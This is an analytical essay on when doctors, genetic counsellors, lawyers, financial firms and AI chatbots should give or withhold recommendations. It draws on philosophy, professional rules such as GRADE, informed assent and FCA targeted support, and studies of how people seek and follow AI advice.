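People also need some way to tell whose judgement to trust. In *The Problem of Authority*, a 2006 revision of his account, Raz added that an authority can be legitimate only if its subjects can know that it is. Kirby finds other passages in Raz that seem to conflict with this, and argues that obeying an authority is consistent with relying on one's own judgement only if one believes the authority meets the conditions. A patient who obeys an excellent surgeon merely because she sounds confident may do well, but only by luck.

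Raz designed his test for commands, which are meant to create a duty and to stop people from acting on their own reasons to the contrary. A recommendation does neither, so the friend may lack the authority to decide about the job and still be free to say "I think you should stay." If an adviser fails Raz's test, that counts against letting them make a value-laden decision, but not against asking their advice about it.

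### What can go wrong when people hand decisions over

Someone who says "you decide" may be exhausted or frightened, and might not say it after a night's sleep. Sunstein lists stress among the ordinary reasons for not wanting to choose, but stress can also make the request less carefully considered. In the Dutch study of radiation doses, the men who felt more hopeless were more likely to decline to choose, so a doctor who accepted every such request without question would sometimes be acting on a patient's hopelessness.

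But fear and tiredness affect other decisions too. If a man is too frightened to decide whom to trust, he is probably too frightened to compare two treatments, which is harder. Making him choose would not restore his autonomy. If the decision can wait, his doctor can let him rest and ask again. Otherwise, she can recommend one and make it easy for him to change his mind.

Repeated delegation may also make people dependent. Sunstein points out that people can give too much weight to the immediate effort of choosing and too little to the benefits of learning how, so handing over a decision today may leave them worse off later. He doubts that this justifies forcing people to choose, since nothing suggests that decisions to delegate go wrong especially often. People tend to be overconfident, so those who admit they would choose badly may well be right. His argument is persuasive for one-time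 decisions, such as the choice of a cancer treatment, but less so for decisions about money or relationships, which people face throughout their lives and won't always have a trustworthy adviser for.

Some decisions may be too central to a person's life to give away. Sunstein mentions religious convictions and the choice of a spouse, and concedes that it's hard to say which other decisions belong with them. He thinks medical decisions usually don't, because patients often defer to doctors when the stakes are high and we generally accept this. We may be wrong to accept this, but it would be odd to let people refuse life-saving treatment and forbid them to let a surgeon choose between two operations.

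Moral questions raise a different difficulty. In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), the philosopher Alison Hills imagines Eleanor, who enjoys meat but has begun to wonder whether eating it is wrong. Instead of thinking it through, she asks a reliable friend, who tells her it is wrong, and she believes him. Hills accepts that Eleanor might now know that eating meat is wrong. But Eleanor doesn't understand why, so she can't explain it to anyone else or work out what to think about a similar case. Hills argues that people need this understanding to act well for the right reasons, so they shouldn't simply take someone's word on moral questions.

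Hills distinguishes taking someone's word from taking moral advice, which means listening to another person's view and then examining it for oneself. Her argument is therefore a strong objection to "just tell me what's right" but hardly applies to a recommendation with reasons. Deferring may still be better when time is short and a mistake would harm someone else. If a son has to decide tonight about his unconscious mother's treatment, making a good decision matters more than being able to explain the ethics of it.

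Brown has a more practical worry, that doctors often know less than their patients suppose. She doesn't think deferring to an expert threatens autonomy in itself. She cites studies in which between 28% and 40% of doctors got at least one of three simple numerical questions wrong, such as converting a percentage into a number out of 1,000. Research has also found that many doctors misjudge how likely it is that a patient with a positive screening test has the disease. Patients who don't know this will trust medical advice more than it deserves.

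Patients who do know it may not be much better off. A doctor who is weak in statistics still usually knows more than they do, so following her remains sensible. If they disagree with her, they can legally refuse what she offers, but holding out against a medical team takes unusual confidence, and they may struggle to get what they want instead. Brown's examples include women who want a caesarean section without a medical reason and people with chronic fatigue syndrome who are unhappy with their care.

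A doctor can also prevent a patient from disagreeing by leaving something out. In a Scottish case that reached the UK Supreme Court in 2015, an obstetrician didn't tell her patient, Mrs Montgomery, that the baby's shoulders might get stuck during birth. The obstetrician thought the warning would probably lead Mrs Montgomery to prefer a caesarean, which she didn't believe was in Mrs Montgomery's interest. The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and he was starved of oxygen and developed cerebral palsy. Mrs Montgomery couldn't discount her doctor's judgement about the caesarean, because she didn't know the doctor had made one.

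None of this means doctors should stop recommending treatments. Withholding an opinion wouldn't have helped Mrs Montgomery, who needed to hear about the risk. Brown recommends that doctors be more open about what they don't know and that patients get second opinions. She also favours the philosopher Jennifer Lackey's view that we should treat experts as advisers, weighing our own reasons alongside theirs, and not as authorities whose beliefs replace our own. A doctor can encourage this by saying how sure she is, and by arranging the treatment the patient prefers as willingly as the one she recommended.

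Delegation can also be unfair to the person who has to decide. Sunstein gives the example of a parent who leaves every decision about a child's drinking problem to the other parent. The second parent might decide well and still have good reason to resent being left to decide.

### A parent in intensive care

A father has spent three nights beside his newborn daughter, who is on a ventilator after a severe brain haemorrhage. The doctors believe she will die within days whatever they do, and that the ventilator is prolonging her suffering. When they ask whether he wants to keep her on it, he says, "I can't. You decide."

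The doctors know that more treatment won't save her, and he badly needs to know that too. They are also fairly sure what should happen. A strict believer in restraint would still tell him that only he can make this choice. But if the doctors describe withdrawing treatment and continuing it as equal options, they give him a false picture and make him feel that her death depends on his answer.

The doctor could first ask what he means, because White and colleagues found that many families would rather not hear a recommendation. If he does want her to take the lead, she might say, "I think we should stop the ventilator and keep her comfortable. We'd wait until your wife is here. If you want something different, tell me, and we'll talk about it." He can then agree without having to state the decision himself, or he can object. Experiments with students by Botti and colleagues offer weak evidence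 that a firm recommendation eases the burden of choosing.

The decision is about his daughter's life, so more is at stake than the father's autonomy. That makes it more important to get the decision right, and it limits how far he or the doctor can follow his wishes. If the baby might instead survive with a serious disability, the doctor would have much less reason to take the lead, because the decision would depend on what kind of life is worth having, and doctors have no special knowledge of that. The doctor could still recommend a course based on what the parents have told her, but she should press them harder to take part, and let them sleep first if the baby's condition allows it.

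### A pregnant woman after a diagnosis

A woman learns at 14 weeks that the baby she is expecting has Down's syndrome. She asks a genetic counsellor whether she should continue the pregnancy.

Here the case for withholding a recommendation is much stronger. The counsellor knows about the condition, but whether to continue the pregnancy also depends on the woman's beliefs about the moral status of a fetus, what she wants for her family, and what she is willing to go through. Thoughtful people disagree about all of these. If the counsellor said "I think you should end it" or "I think you should have the baby", she would mostly be presenting her own moral opinion as professional advice. The woman will also live with her choice for decades, and perhaps have to explain it to her other children, so she has good reason to want to understand it herself.

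But the woman may need much more than a leaflet. The counsellor should check that she has had a diagnostic test and not only a screening test, since professionals often misread screening results for Down's syndrome. The counsellor can describe how much people with the condition vary, and offer to put the woman in touch with parents raising a child who has it and with others who ended a pregnancy. She can also say what seems to follow from the woman's own words. If the woman says that she has always believed she would continue, but that her husband calls her selfish, the counsellor can tell her, "If that belief still matters most to you, it points towards continuing." The counsellor should then find out in private whether the husband is pressuring her.

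This conditional recommendation leaves the moral question with the woman. If she asks again, "But what do *you* think I should do?", the counsellor can explain that her training doesn't make her a better judge of this than anyone else, and stay to help the woman work it out. If the pregnancy were endangering the woman's life, the counsellor would have a reason to be more directive. She or a doctor should then say clearly how great the danger is and what they advise, although the woman could still refuse.

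### Someone who always asks

A 34-year-old woman lets her older brother make most of her important decisions. He chose her degree, her flat and her job. He is sensible, and she has done well. Now she asks him whether she should leave her partner.

She may have had good reason each time she asked. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dworkin regards autonomy as a condition of the whole person, not of particular acts. On that view, many reasonable decisions to delegate could still leave her with too little control over her life. Whether they do depends partly on whether she would endorse the arrangement if she thought about it. Plenty of couples let one partner handle all the money and are content. But if she is ashamed of relying on her brother, or frightened of what would happen if he died, going along with her requests may not be what she wants.

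Her brother could tell her that the pattern worries him and ask whether it worries her. If it does, they can agree that she will start with decisions that are easy to undo, and that she'll tell him what she thinks before he gives his opinion. This would be better than refusing to advise her any more for her own good, which would be the paternalism Sunstein describes and could leave her without help in a crisis, with no practice at deciding.

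He shouldn't decide about her partner, because the choice is very personal and she would live with the result. He can still give an opinion, especially if he has seen something she is playing down. If the partner has been violent, "it's your life" would be a poor response. If he is simply tired of being responsible for her, he's entitled to say so, but he shouldn't pretend he is leaving the choice to her for the sake of her independence.

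### When withholding is respectful and when it is abdication

The three cases suggest that an adviser can respectfully withhold a recommendation in any of these situations:

- The person doesn't want one.
- The adviser doesn't know enough about the facts or the person's values, can't find out in time, and says so.
- The answer depends on a moral or personal commitment that the adviser's expertise doesn't cover, and the adviser goes on helping the person think.
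- The adviser has a stake in the answer, or so much power over the person that they could hardly refuse, and can send them to someone more suitable.
- The person has agreed to practise deciding alone, and a mistake would be easy to put right.

If none of these applies, an adviser who withholds a recommendation is abdicating when the person has asked for one and is worse placed to choose without it. Her motive doesn't change this. A doctor who stays silent because she sincerely believes in autonomy leaves the man with prostate cancer in the same position as one who stays silent for fear of being sued. Not knowing what he values is also no excuse if she never asked him.

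Whether the adviser has a duty to help also matters. A stranger on a train who declines to comment on someone's job offer has done nothing wrong, but people consult doctors and lawyers for their judgement, and some professions have written rules about when to give it. The neonatologists who were confident about what should be done for a baby but wouldn't recommend it may have had good reason if the parents didn't want to hear it or if the confidence rested on the doctors' own values. But if the parents had asked and the confidence rested on the medical facts, the doctors were abdicating their responsibility.

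## What rules have doctors, counsellors and other professions adopted?

Several professions have written rules about when to recommend a choice to a client, each in response to a particular danger. Genetic counsellors wanted to avoid steering people's decisions about having children. American lawyers worried about colleagues telling clients only what they wanted to hear. British financial regulators worried about firms selling people unsuitable products.

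### Genetic counselling and the memory of eugenics

In the first half of the twentieth century, eugenicists in Europe and the United States tried to improve the population by controlling who had children, and some governments sterilised people by force. Genetic counselling became a separate profession later. *Disability, Genetic Counseling, and Medical Education* dates the first master's programme to 1969, and explains that respect for patients' autonomy helped counsellors distinguish their work from state control of reproduction. *Attitudes Towards Non-directiveness Among Medical Geneticists in Germany and Switzerland* (Eichinger, Elger and colleagues, 2024) adds that the profession wanted to break with paternalistic medicine and was responding to growing recognition of women's rights.

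Non-directiveness also suited the genetic tests of the time. They rarely led to treatment, so the only decision for a pregnant woman with a worrying result was often whether to continue the pregnancy, which was largely a moral question.

Some versions of the rule are very strict. *Haematologists as Genetic Counsellors for Haemoglobinopathies*, a review about inherited blood disorders, warns that some couples will ask "What would you do doctor?" It advises doctors to help them reason but never to express an opinion. German and Swiss law requires non-directive counselling for prenatal tests and for predictive tests, which show whether a healthy person is likely to develop a disease. *Non‐Directiveness and Authenticity in the Predictive Genetic Clinic* defends this approach for predictive tests because the result can change the patient's life while hardly affecting the counsellor's.

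### What counsellors did in real consultations

Michie and colleagues (1997), in *Nondirectiveness in Genetic-Counseling*, checked whether genetic counsellors lived up to the ideal of being nondirective. In transcripts of 131 consultations, they counted an average of 5.8 pieces of advice per consultation, 5.8 statements evaluating what the client did, thought or felt, and 1.7 selectively encouraging it. None of the 11 counsellors described their style as "not at all" directive, and half the clients who faced a decision felt that the counsellor had steered them.

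The researchers counted advice about any behaviour, so the six recommendations in each meeting may not all have been about testing or pregnancy. More surprisingly, the three measures of directiveness were unrelated. Clients whose counsellors gave more advice were no more likely to feel steered, and counsellors who thought of themselves as directive didn't give more advice. A counsellor who avoids recommendations may therefore still seem directive to her clients. None of the measures was linked to clients' anxiety or their satisfaction with the information, so the study gives no evidence that directiveness harmed or helped them.

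Counsellors gave more advice to clients of lower socioeconomic status and to those they judged to be very worried. They may have been responding to greater need, but they may also have trusted poorer clients less to decide for themselves.

Geneticists also disagree about what the rule means. Eichinger and colleagues interviewed 20 of them, and some thought it meant presenting neutral information and leaving the decision entirely to the family. Others were willing to recommend an option as long as the family could refuse. If parents asked, one geneticist would tell them his or her own probable choice, while explaining that he or she had never been in their situation: "I don't understand being non-directive as locking arms and not telling." The same geneticist said this takes five minutes that nobody pays for.

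In *The Directiveness that Dare Not Speak Its Name*, Chańska and Grunt-Mejer (2022) surveyed 35 clinical geneticists in Poland, nearly a third of the country's total. The geneticists considered non-directiveness important, although 63% accepted exceptions. When asked which behaviours were directive, 27 picked answering the question "What would you do?", but only 23 picked giving the patient overly optimistic information. This seems the wrong way round, because a patient can discount an opinion more easily than a prognosis she doesn't know is slanted.

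### Why many counsellors now recommend more

Genetic tests now often reveal a risk that doctors can reduce. A woman who carries a variant that greatly raises her risk of breast cancer, for example, can have extra screening or preventive surgery, and so can a sister who also carries it.

De Wert, van El and colleagues (2025), in *Cascade counselling and testing. Recommendations of the European Society of Human Genetics*, advise counsellors to be more directive when relatives face a high risk of serious harm that treatment could prevent or greatly reduce. They should then stress the benefits of testing, clearly recommend that the patient tell their relatives, and try to persuade a reluctant patient with reasons. The society advises against this directive approach when the risk is low or little can be done about it, and still considers non-directiveness paramount in reproductive counselling.

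The new advice rests partly on the interests of people who aren't at the consultation. A man who doesn't tell his brother about an inherited heart condition is making a decision that could lead to his brother's death. Only about 40% of at-risk relatives take up counselling and testing for inherited cardiovascular diseases. De Wert and colleagues admit that the reasons are hard to separate, and some relatives decide against a test after good counselling.

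The American genetic counsellor Leila Jamal makes a broader case for recommendations in *Re-examining Nondirectiveness*, an interview with the magazine of the National Society of Genetic Counselors. She thinks counsellors shouldn't be shy about their expertise when a course of action is clearly in the patient's interest, and that a patient who decides against the recommendation can still have made a good shared decision. Counsellors in the United Arab Emirates describe a similar "semi-directive" approach in *Voices in practice*, of gently guiding patients who are overwhelmed or strongly defer to professionals.

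Several of the German and Swiss geneticists had already moved in this direction. One said that a geneticist who stayed neutral about a treatable tumour would be in the wrong profession. But another gave up non-directiveness when a patient wanted a termination that the geneticist considered unethical. The rule exists to prevent that kind of pressure, so letting each geneticist decide when it applies is risky.

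Where non-directiveness is still the rule, it doesn't require counsellors to be passive. Warton and Vears (2026) interviewed 23 Australian genetic counsellors for *Personal values, professional responsibilities and non-invasive prenatal testing*, some of whom challenged patients whose decisions seemed to conflict with their stated values. Eichinger and colleagues quote the geneticist Angus Clarke's warning that a counsellor who confuses non-directiveness with neutrality may leave patients feeling abandoned.

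Counsellors can avoid this without answering every personal question. Greve, Veach and colleagues (2020), in *Genetic counselor and proxy patient perceptions of genetic counselor responses*, asked 147 genetic counsellors and 201 women from the public to rate replies to a pregnant patient who asks, "What would you do if you were me?" The purpose of the reply strongly affected the ratings. In one experiment the counsellor disclosed something in answer to the question, and both groups gave the highest marks to personal answers that guided or reassured the patient. In the other she declined to answer or redirected the question, and both groups preferred a reply that redirected it in a reassuring way.

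The women also rated literal replies as more skilful than the counsellors did, so counsellors may undervalue plain speaking. But both groups were rating written replies to an imaginary patient, and their ratings don't show which reply would lead to a better decision.

### Strong and weak recommendations in medicine

Doctors can often start from a guideline panel's recommendation. Many panels use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) to decide how firm a recommendation should be. *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt and colleagues, 2025) advises panels to make a strong recommendation when the benefits of a treatment clearly outweigh its harms and burdens, and a conditional (or weak) one when the balance is less clear. A strong recommendation generally requires evidence of high or moderate certainty. Panels begin with research on what patients value and on the smallest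 difference in each outcome that patients would consider important. They then state the values behind the recommendation, so that a doctor can see whether her patient shares them.

An earlier paper, Guyatt and colleagues' *Going from evidence to recommendations*, explains what the two grades mean for a doctor and patient. A strong recommendation means most informed patients would choose the treatment. The doctor can recommend it without a long discussion of values, as she might recommend surgery for a broken hip, though a patient may still refuse. A weak recommendation means patients will choose differently depending on their values, so the doctor has to learn what her patient cares about before she can say what suits him.

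In GRADE, a "conditional" recommendation is one that favours an option with reservations, and the panel may not state what would change its answer. The term can mislead because readers may expect conditional advice to name its condition, as in "If staying near your family matters most, decline." A doctor can make the panel's recommendation more useful by adding a condition, for example by telling a patient, "The guideline leans towards monitoring, but if you're most afraid of the cancer spreading, surgery makes more sense."

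A guideline panel may make a weak recommendation because the evidence is poor and nobody knows which treatment works better. The doctor should then admit this, since asking the patient about his values won't show which one does. A panel may also make a weak recommendation when the evidence is good but reasonable people disagree about the trade-off, as they do about early prostate cancer. Once the doctor knows what a patient with this cancer values, she may be able to recommend a treatment quite firmly, even if the guideline's recommendation is weak.

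### Informed assent

In intensive care, the right medical decision is sometimes clear, but asking the family to agree to it could hurt them. In 2007, the intensive care doctor J. Randall Curtis and the law professor Robert Burt proposed "informed assent" for such cases.

*The Use of Informed Assent in Withholding Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation in the ICU* (Curtis, 2012) discusses a fictional patient, Ms Rose, who has advanced lung cancer and is getting weaker. Her doctor tells her four children that trying to restart her heart if it stopped wouldn't improve her chances of leaving hospital and would cause her a lot of discomfort. From what they have told him about her, he thinks she wouldn't want it. He says that unless anyone disagrees, he'll write in her chart that staff shouldn't attempt it. Several of the children nod slightly. Afterwards a nurse angrily tells him that he didn't give the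 family a chance to choose.

Under informed consent, the doctor would have asked the children to refuse resuscitation on their mother's behalf. Curtis thinks this can add to a family's guilt when the treatment has almost no chance of working. He cites studies in which relatives had more symptoms of anxiety, depression or post-traumatic stress if they had taken part in decisions, or had a different role from the one they wanted. With informed assent, the doctor still explains the risks and benefits in full and makes a specific recommendation, then invites the family to leave the decision to her. The family can object, but they don't have to authorise anything.

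Curtis sets several limits on the method:

- The treatment must be exceedingly unlikely to help. A doctor who is unsure whether it would work shouldn't use informed assent.
- The decision mustn't depend on the doctor's view of whether the patient's future life would be worth living. She may still give a recommendation on that basis, but she has to explain that it is a value judgement.
- The doctor should find out what part each relative wants to play. Some see taking responsibility for the decision as a last gift to the patient.
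- If the family objects, Curtis generally doesn't refuse resuscitation, but keeps it available while they try to reach agreement. He may refuse some very resource-intensive treatments.

He also advises doctors to discuss stopping a treatment more thoroughly than not starting one, because families find it harder.

Informed assent is partly a compromise between making families decide and letting doctors decide without them. *Ethics of Unilateral DNR Orders* (2018) reports a study in which physicians were evenly divided over whether doctors should issue do-not-resuscitate orders without consent from the patient or family.

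The nurse's objection still has some force. *Practical approaches to the tasks of preserving autonomy and respecting vulnerability* (Ramos, Vasconcelos and Dadalto, 2025) distinguishes informed assent, in which the family agrees to let the doctor decide, from informed non-dissent, in which the doctor announces a decision and goes ahead unless someone objects. By these definitions, "unless anyone disagrees" looks more like non-dissent, although Curtis treats it as informed assent. A daughter who says "please, you decide" has delegated the decision, but one who says nothing may be too shocked or too much in awe of the doctor to object.

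Ramos and colleagues warn that doctors can unintentionally describe a plan in a way that makes it very hard to disagree. They also think that doctors who keep using either method may be finding the situation difficult themselves, and that continued use can lead to paternalistic decisions. A doctor could reduce these risks by asking a question that needs an answer, such as "Would you like me to take responsibility for this, or shall we decide it together?"

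There is little evidence on how families fare. Curtis reports only that, in his experience, most have deferred to him. *Decision vacuum and prepared delegation in cancer end-of-life decision-making* (Kuroda, Iimura and Kuroda, 2026), a review of 136 studies, reports that informed assent reduced the burden on relatives in discussions about resuscitation. But it also describes a study in which bereaved families had more regrets about where the patient received care when a doctor had led that decision than when the family had shared it. The review concludes that delegation works better when staff have first found out what the patient values, though it didn't assess the quality of the studies.

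### Candid lawyers

The American Bar Association's Model Rule 2.1, which most states have adopted in some form, requires lawyers to exercise independent judgement and give candid advice. According to the official commentary, clients are entitled to an honest assessment even if they won't like it. A lawyer who expects her client to lose at trial should therefore tell him so, rather than just list the arguments on each side. Lawyers may also raise moral, economic and social considerations.

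Client-centred counselling, which American law schools began to teach in the 1970s, draws on the work of Carl Rogers. The lawyer helps the client work out what each option would mean for his money, family and peace of mind, then leaves him to weigh them. In stricter versions of the approach, she is reluctant to say which option she favours in case he simply defers to her.

In many cases a lawyer can follow both approaches. Suppose an employee has sued over his dismissal and the company offers him $40,000 to settle. Under another of the Model Rules the decision is his, so his lawyer can tell him that he'll probably lose at trial without taking the choice away. He needs that estimate to decide how much to risk for a public hearing. The approaches conflict if he says the hearing matters more to him than the money and his lawyer thinks he'll regret turning down the offer. A strictly client-centred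 lawyer might keep that opinion to herself, whereas Rule 2.1 supports telling him.

### Financial advice and targeted support

In Britain, a financial adviser who recommends an investment must normally check that it suits the customer's circumstances, and may have to pay compensation if it doesn't. A firm that offers only guidance can explain how pensions and investments work, but can't tell the customer which one to choose. These rules protect people from bad recommendations but leave many without any advice on what to choose. Pension Policy International's *Nearly half of UK adults expect to use targeted support* (2026) reports a KPMG survey in which 58% of adults had never sought professional advice on pensions or long-term savings.

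The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates these firms, has created a middle option called targeted support. Its board confirmed the rules in February 2026, according to the FCA's *PS25/22*, and they took effect on 6 April. Firms with the right permission can suggest a product or an action designed for a group of customers with similar characteristics. A&O Shearman's *UK FCA Near-Final Rules On New Targeted Support* explains that firms don't have to assess whether the suggestion suits each individual, but must still meet the FCA's general duty to consumers and its rules on how they design and sell products.

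A firm might, for example, identify customers in their thirties with steady incomes and large cash savings, and suggest that they put some of the money into a particular fund. Under the main test, quoted in Investment International's *FCA confirms introduction of targeted support from spring 2026* (2025), the firm must have reasonable grounds to think that the support will leave the client in a better position than no support would.

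This is a modest standard, because it compares the suggestion with no help, not with good individual advice. It makes sense for people who would otherwise leave their savings in cash for decades. But a customer who needs the money for a house deposit next spring could lose some of it by investing, and the firm may not know about the planned purchase. Customers could also think that a suggestion designed for people like them is personal advice.

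### What makes advisers more or less directive

The rules in medicine and genetics allow advisers to speak more firmly when the evidence is good and most people would want the same thing. A geneticist can urge a patient to warn her sister about the risk of a preventable cancer, because nearly everyone wants to avoid one, but should usually not give an opinion on abortion, which people disagree about deeply.

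It is harder to say how reversibility should affect a recommendation. A woman can't undo an abortion, which is a good reason not to push her into one, but the effects of a late cancer diagnosis may also be permanent, which is a good reason to press a patient to have a test. A mistake does more harm when it can't be reversed, but either giving advice or withholding it could be the mistake. Informed assent is easier to defend for withholding resuscitation than for removing a ventilator, partly because a family can change their minds about a do-not-resuscitate order while the patient is still alive.

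An adviser with a conflict of interest has a reason to avoid making recommendations, or at least to be open about the conflict. Eugenic programmes put the state's aims ahead of the family's, and an investment firm may earn more if customers buy its own funds. But declining to recommend doesn't remove the conflict, because a firm that gives only guidance can still choose which products to explain.

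### When silence protects the adviser

An adviser may also withhold a recommendation because it could lead to a complaint, a lawsuit or a bad conscience, and the client can't easily tell this motive from respect for their choice.

At the time of the Polish survey, a woman could end a pregnancy because of a severe fetal abnormality only if a doctor certified it. Chańska and Grunt-Mejer asked the geneticists who should decide whether an abnormality was severe enough. Nineteen of the 35 wanted a special committee, ten wanted a list of conditions, and only one thought the pregnant woman's opinion was sufficient. The legal requirement for a certificate may have influenced their answers, but respect for women's choices can't explain why geneticists who valued non-directiveness so highly wanted to leave the decision to a committee or a list. Chańska and Grunt-Mejer suggest that they were reluctant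 to take personal responsibility for abortions in a very conservative climate.

Liability seems to matter in finance too. Lovegrove, in *FCA confirms targeted support framework under PS25/22*, describes targeted support as a way for firms to give more personal help without making what the law counts as a personal recommendation. Firms would have had little use for a new legal category if they had held back only out of respect for their customers' independence. CMS's *Targeted support* reports that firms had raised concerns about compensation, and that the FCA and the ombudsman issued a joint statement about how complaints would work.

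An adviser's actions after withholding an opinion are often more informative than the reason she gives for withholding it. A genetic counsellor who respects a pregnant woman's choice will stay to help her think and make sure she can get the care she chooses. One of the Australian counsellors interviewed by Warton and Vears described a colleague who had willingly arranged a patient's prenatal test but refused to arrange a termination when the result was complicated. Several hospitals then passed the patient back and forth because none wanted to take responsibility for her.

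## What do people want from an AI adviser, and what does its advice do to them?

Many people now take questions like these to a chatbot. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that people sought personal guidance in about 6% of the conversations it studied with the company's chatbot, Claude (37,657 of about 639,000). The researchers randomly sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept only unique users. They counted a conversation as personal guidance if someone asked what they should do in their own life, with questions such as "Should I…?" or "What do I do about…?", but excluded requests for facts or general opinions.

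Health and wellness made up 27% of these, careers 26%, relationships 12% and personal finance 11%. The man with prostate cancer and the person with the job offer would be asking about the two most common subjects.

An AI model sorted the conversations and will have made some mistakes. Claude's users also aren't typical of the public. The 6% is a share of conversations, so the share of people who ask for guidance at some point is probably higher. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, cite surveys and usage data suggesting that up to 20% of chatbot users regularly ask for personal advice.

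In 22% of the guidance conversations, people mentioned that they had looked for help elsewhere, such as from family, friends or professionals. Others told Claude they were using AI because they couldn't reach or afford a professional. If a chatbot won't give these people a recommendation, they may not get one from anybody.

### Information from an AI, a recommendation from a person

In *Autonomy or Guidance*, Wiesenfeld and Nov asked laypeople what kind of advice they would prefer in a health scenario and a money scenario. Participants considered four designs for an adviser, two of which gave priority to a good outcome. Of the other two, "complete agency" gave the person only information, and "guided agency" added a recommendation.

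Participants consistently rejected designs that restricted their autonomy. They preferred a human expert to give a recommendation as well as information, but an AI to give only information. The preference for recommendations from human experts fits the experiments on such experts by Kassirer and colleagues. Since participants preferred something different from an AI, there is good reason not to assume that those experiments apply to AI.

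Wiesenfeld and Nov suggest that people think AI and human experts have different roles. People may also doubt that an AI is good enough. MIT Sloan reports three experiments in which most people preferred a human adviser to an equally competent AI and would pay more for the human. They preferred the AI when the researchers described it as more competent, or when getting help meant admitting something embarrassing, such as running up debts through frivolous spending.

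These preferences could change as chatbots seem more human. *People want recommendations from human experts, but "just the facts" from AI*, a blog post about the study, quotes Wiesenfeld and Nov on earlier research. That research found that people were much more likely to follow advice from a human than from an AI, but the difference nearly disappeared when the AI had human-like qualities.

What people want from an AI adviser may also depend on how they plan to use it. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), participants comparing AI advisers' answers chose the one whose reasoning matched their values about 10% more often than the one whose decisions did. The difference almost disappeared when they picked an adviser for new tasks, some of which gave the AI more freedom to act. This may be because reasons are most useful to someone who will check the advice before acting on it. But participants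 couldn't see how the advisers would handle the new tasks, so they may have been guessing.

### Advice, coaching or delegation

In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) let 243 people try three kinds of AI help before saying which they preferred. Participants played a bargaining game in groups of three, trading coloured chips that were worth different amounts to different players. Each player knew only their own values. On each turn one player proposed a trade, such as seven red chips for three green ones, and the others accepted or declined. Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of AI help, which they could ignore on any turn.

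| Kind of AI | What it did | Players who used it for at least one proposal | Players who would choose it again | Change in group's gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor | Suggested a move, which the player could change | 72% | 107 | +0.6 points |
| Coach | Commented on the player's own planned move | 62% | 37 | +2.6 points |
| Delegate | Made the move without asking | 65% | 47 | +8.4 points |
| None | – | – | 52 | – |

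The last column compares each group's gains with those of groups that had no AI, which achieved 53.7% of the largest possible total gain. Only the delegate seemed to help much, and its effect was no longer statistically significant once the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. The groups without AI had also played in an earlier study, which makes the comparison less reliable.

Many people who preferred the advisor valued being able to overrule it. One wrote, "I also like that I still have full control." A player who preferred the delegate wrote, "I prefer that someone else make the decision."

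Zhu and colleagues think people did worse with the advisor because they ignored good suggestions or changed them into more cautious trades, but that can't be the whole explanation. Accepted trades that players proposed with the AI were about as common in advisor games as in delegate games, and worth about as much (3.20 against 3.29). Most of the difference came from trades that people proposed without AI, which were better in delegate games. Players also had little time to think about the AI's suggestions, because they had only 60 seconds to propose a trade and the AI took about ten of them.

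Players in the game knew what each chip was worth to them, but the person with the job offer still has to work out how much the money and their father matter. So the study is better evidence that people like to keep a veto than that they would do better without one.

### What people will give up control for

In *Beyond algorithm aversion*, Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025) tested how people weigh control against better results. In each of three experiments, about 210 people rated whether they would rather use an algorithm or a human expert, from 1 (definitely the expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm). The researchers separately varied whether each one gave advice or made the decision automatically, and how good its results were likely to be.

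In the first experiment, which was about investing, whether the expected return was 3% or 21% moved participants' ratings by more than two points, while whether they kept the final say moved them by only about half a point. In the second experiment, participants had £1 of real money to invest, and keeping the final say made no detectable difference.

Control mattered much more in the third experiment, in which participants imagined using a dating service. Keeping the final say changed their ratings by about 1.7 points, while raising the accuracy of the match from 75% to 95% changed them by a little over one point. Control may have mattered less for investments because the better one paid seven times as much as the worse one. But people also have good reason to care more about who picks their date than who picks their shares. They can judge an investment by how much it earns, while the right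 partner depends on what they want from a relationship. The right decision about the job offer probably also depends on what the person wants.

These investors seem far more willing to give up control than the people who paid to keep picking shapes themselves. However, the people picking shapes could do without an algorithm, while the investors had to use either the algorithm or the expert, so an investor who strongly wanted to choose their own shares had no way to show it.

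### What people say and what they do

The blog post quotes Wiesenfeld and Nov, who point out that participants overwhelmingly preferred designs that preserved their agency, yet many people use AI systems that make decisions for them. They ask whether AI should follow people's stated preferences (what they say they want in hypothetical cases) or their revealed preferences (what they choose in practice).

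The two kinds of evidence partly come from different people. Someone who asks Claude "Should I leave him?" presumably wants its opinion, while a survey also includes people who would never ask. But even the same person's stated preferences may not match their behavior. Schaap and colleagues cite research by Himmelstein and Budescu in which people's stated preference for human or algorithmic forecasts didn't predict whether they used the advice.

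People's behaviour doesn't necessarily show what they want. In the bargaining game, 65% of players used the delegate at least once, but only 19% would choose it again. Some probably tried it and didn't like it. People can also use only what a chatbot gives them. If someone wants a list of options but gets a recommendation and follows it because they're tired, the company's records will suggest that they were satisfied with a recommendation.

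Stated preferences have the opposite weakness. People can easily say in a survey that they would rather have the facts and decide for themselves, but many who say so have probably never had to compare three pension plans. To learn which preference people would stand by, researchers would have to ask them again after they had used the advice and lived with the result.

### Whether people follow AI advice and whether it helps

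Luettgau and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, did follow people up. They recruited 2,302 people, chosen to be representative of the UK, who picked health, careers or relationships as a topic. Most then spent 20 minutes discussing a personal issue with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, while a control group talked to it about hobbies and interests.

The researchers randomly varied how strongly the model's instructions stressed safety, whether the instructions asked for specific actions or general advice, and whether the model could see the participant's details and survey answers. Two to three weeks later, about 95% of participants returned to say how they were and whether they had followed the advice.

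Of those who had discussed a personal issue, 75.6% said they had followed the advice. Access to personal information raised the figure from 73.6% to 77.7%, while the other two variations made no detectable difference. People with the most serious problems were the least likely to follow the advice, but 62% of them still did. AI models also rated the stakes of each piece of advice, based on how consequential, reversible and time-consuming it was. People followed high-stakes advice about as often as low-stakes advice.

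These figures are high, but 59.5% of the control group, who had only talked about hobbies, also said they had followed the chatbot's advice. Evidently people will say they followed advice if they have tried a small suggestion. The study also relied on participants' own reports and had no group that got advice from a human, so it can't show that people trust AI too much.

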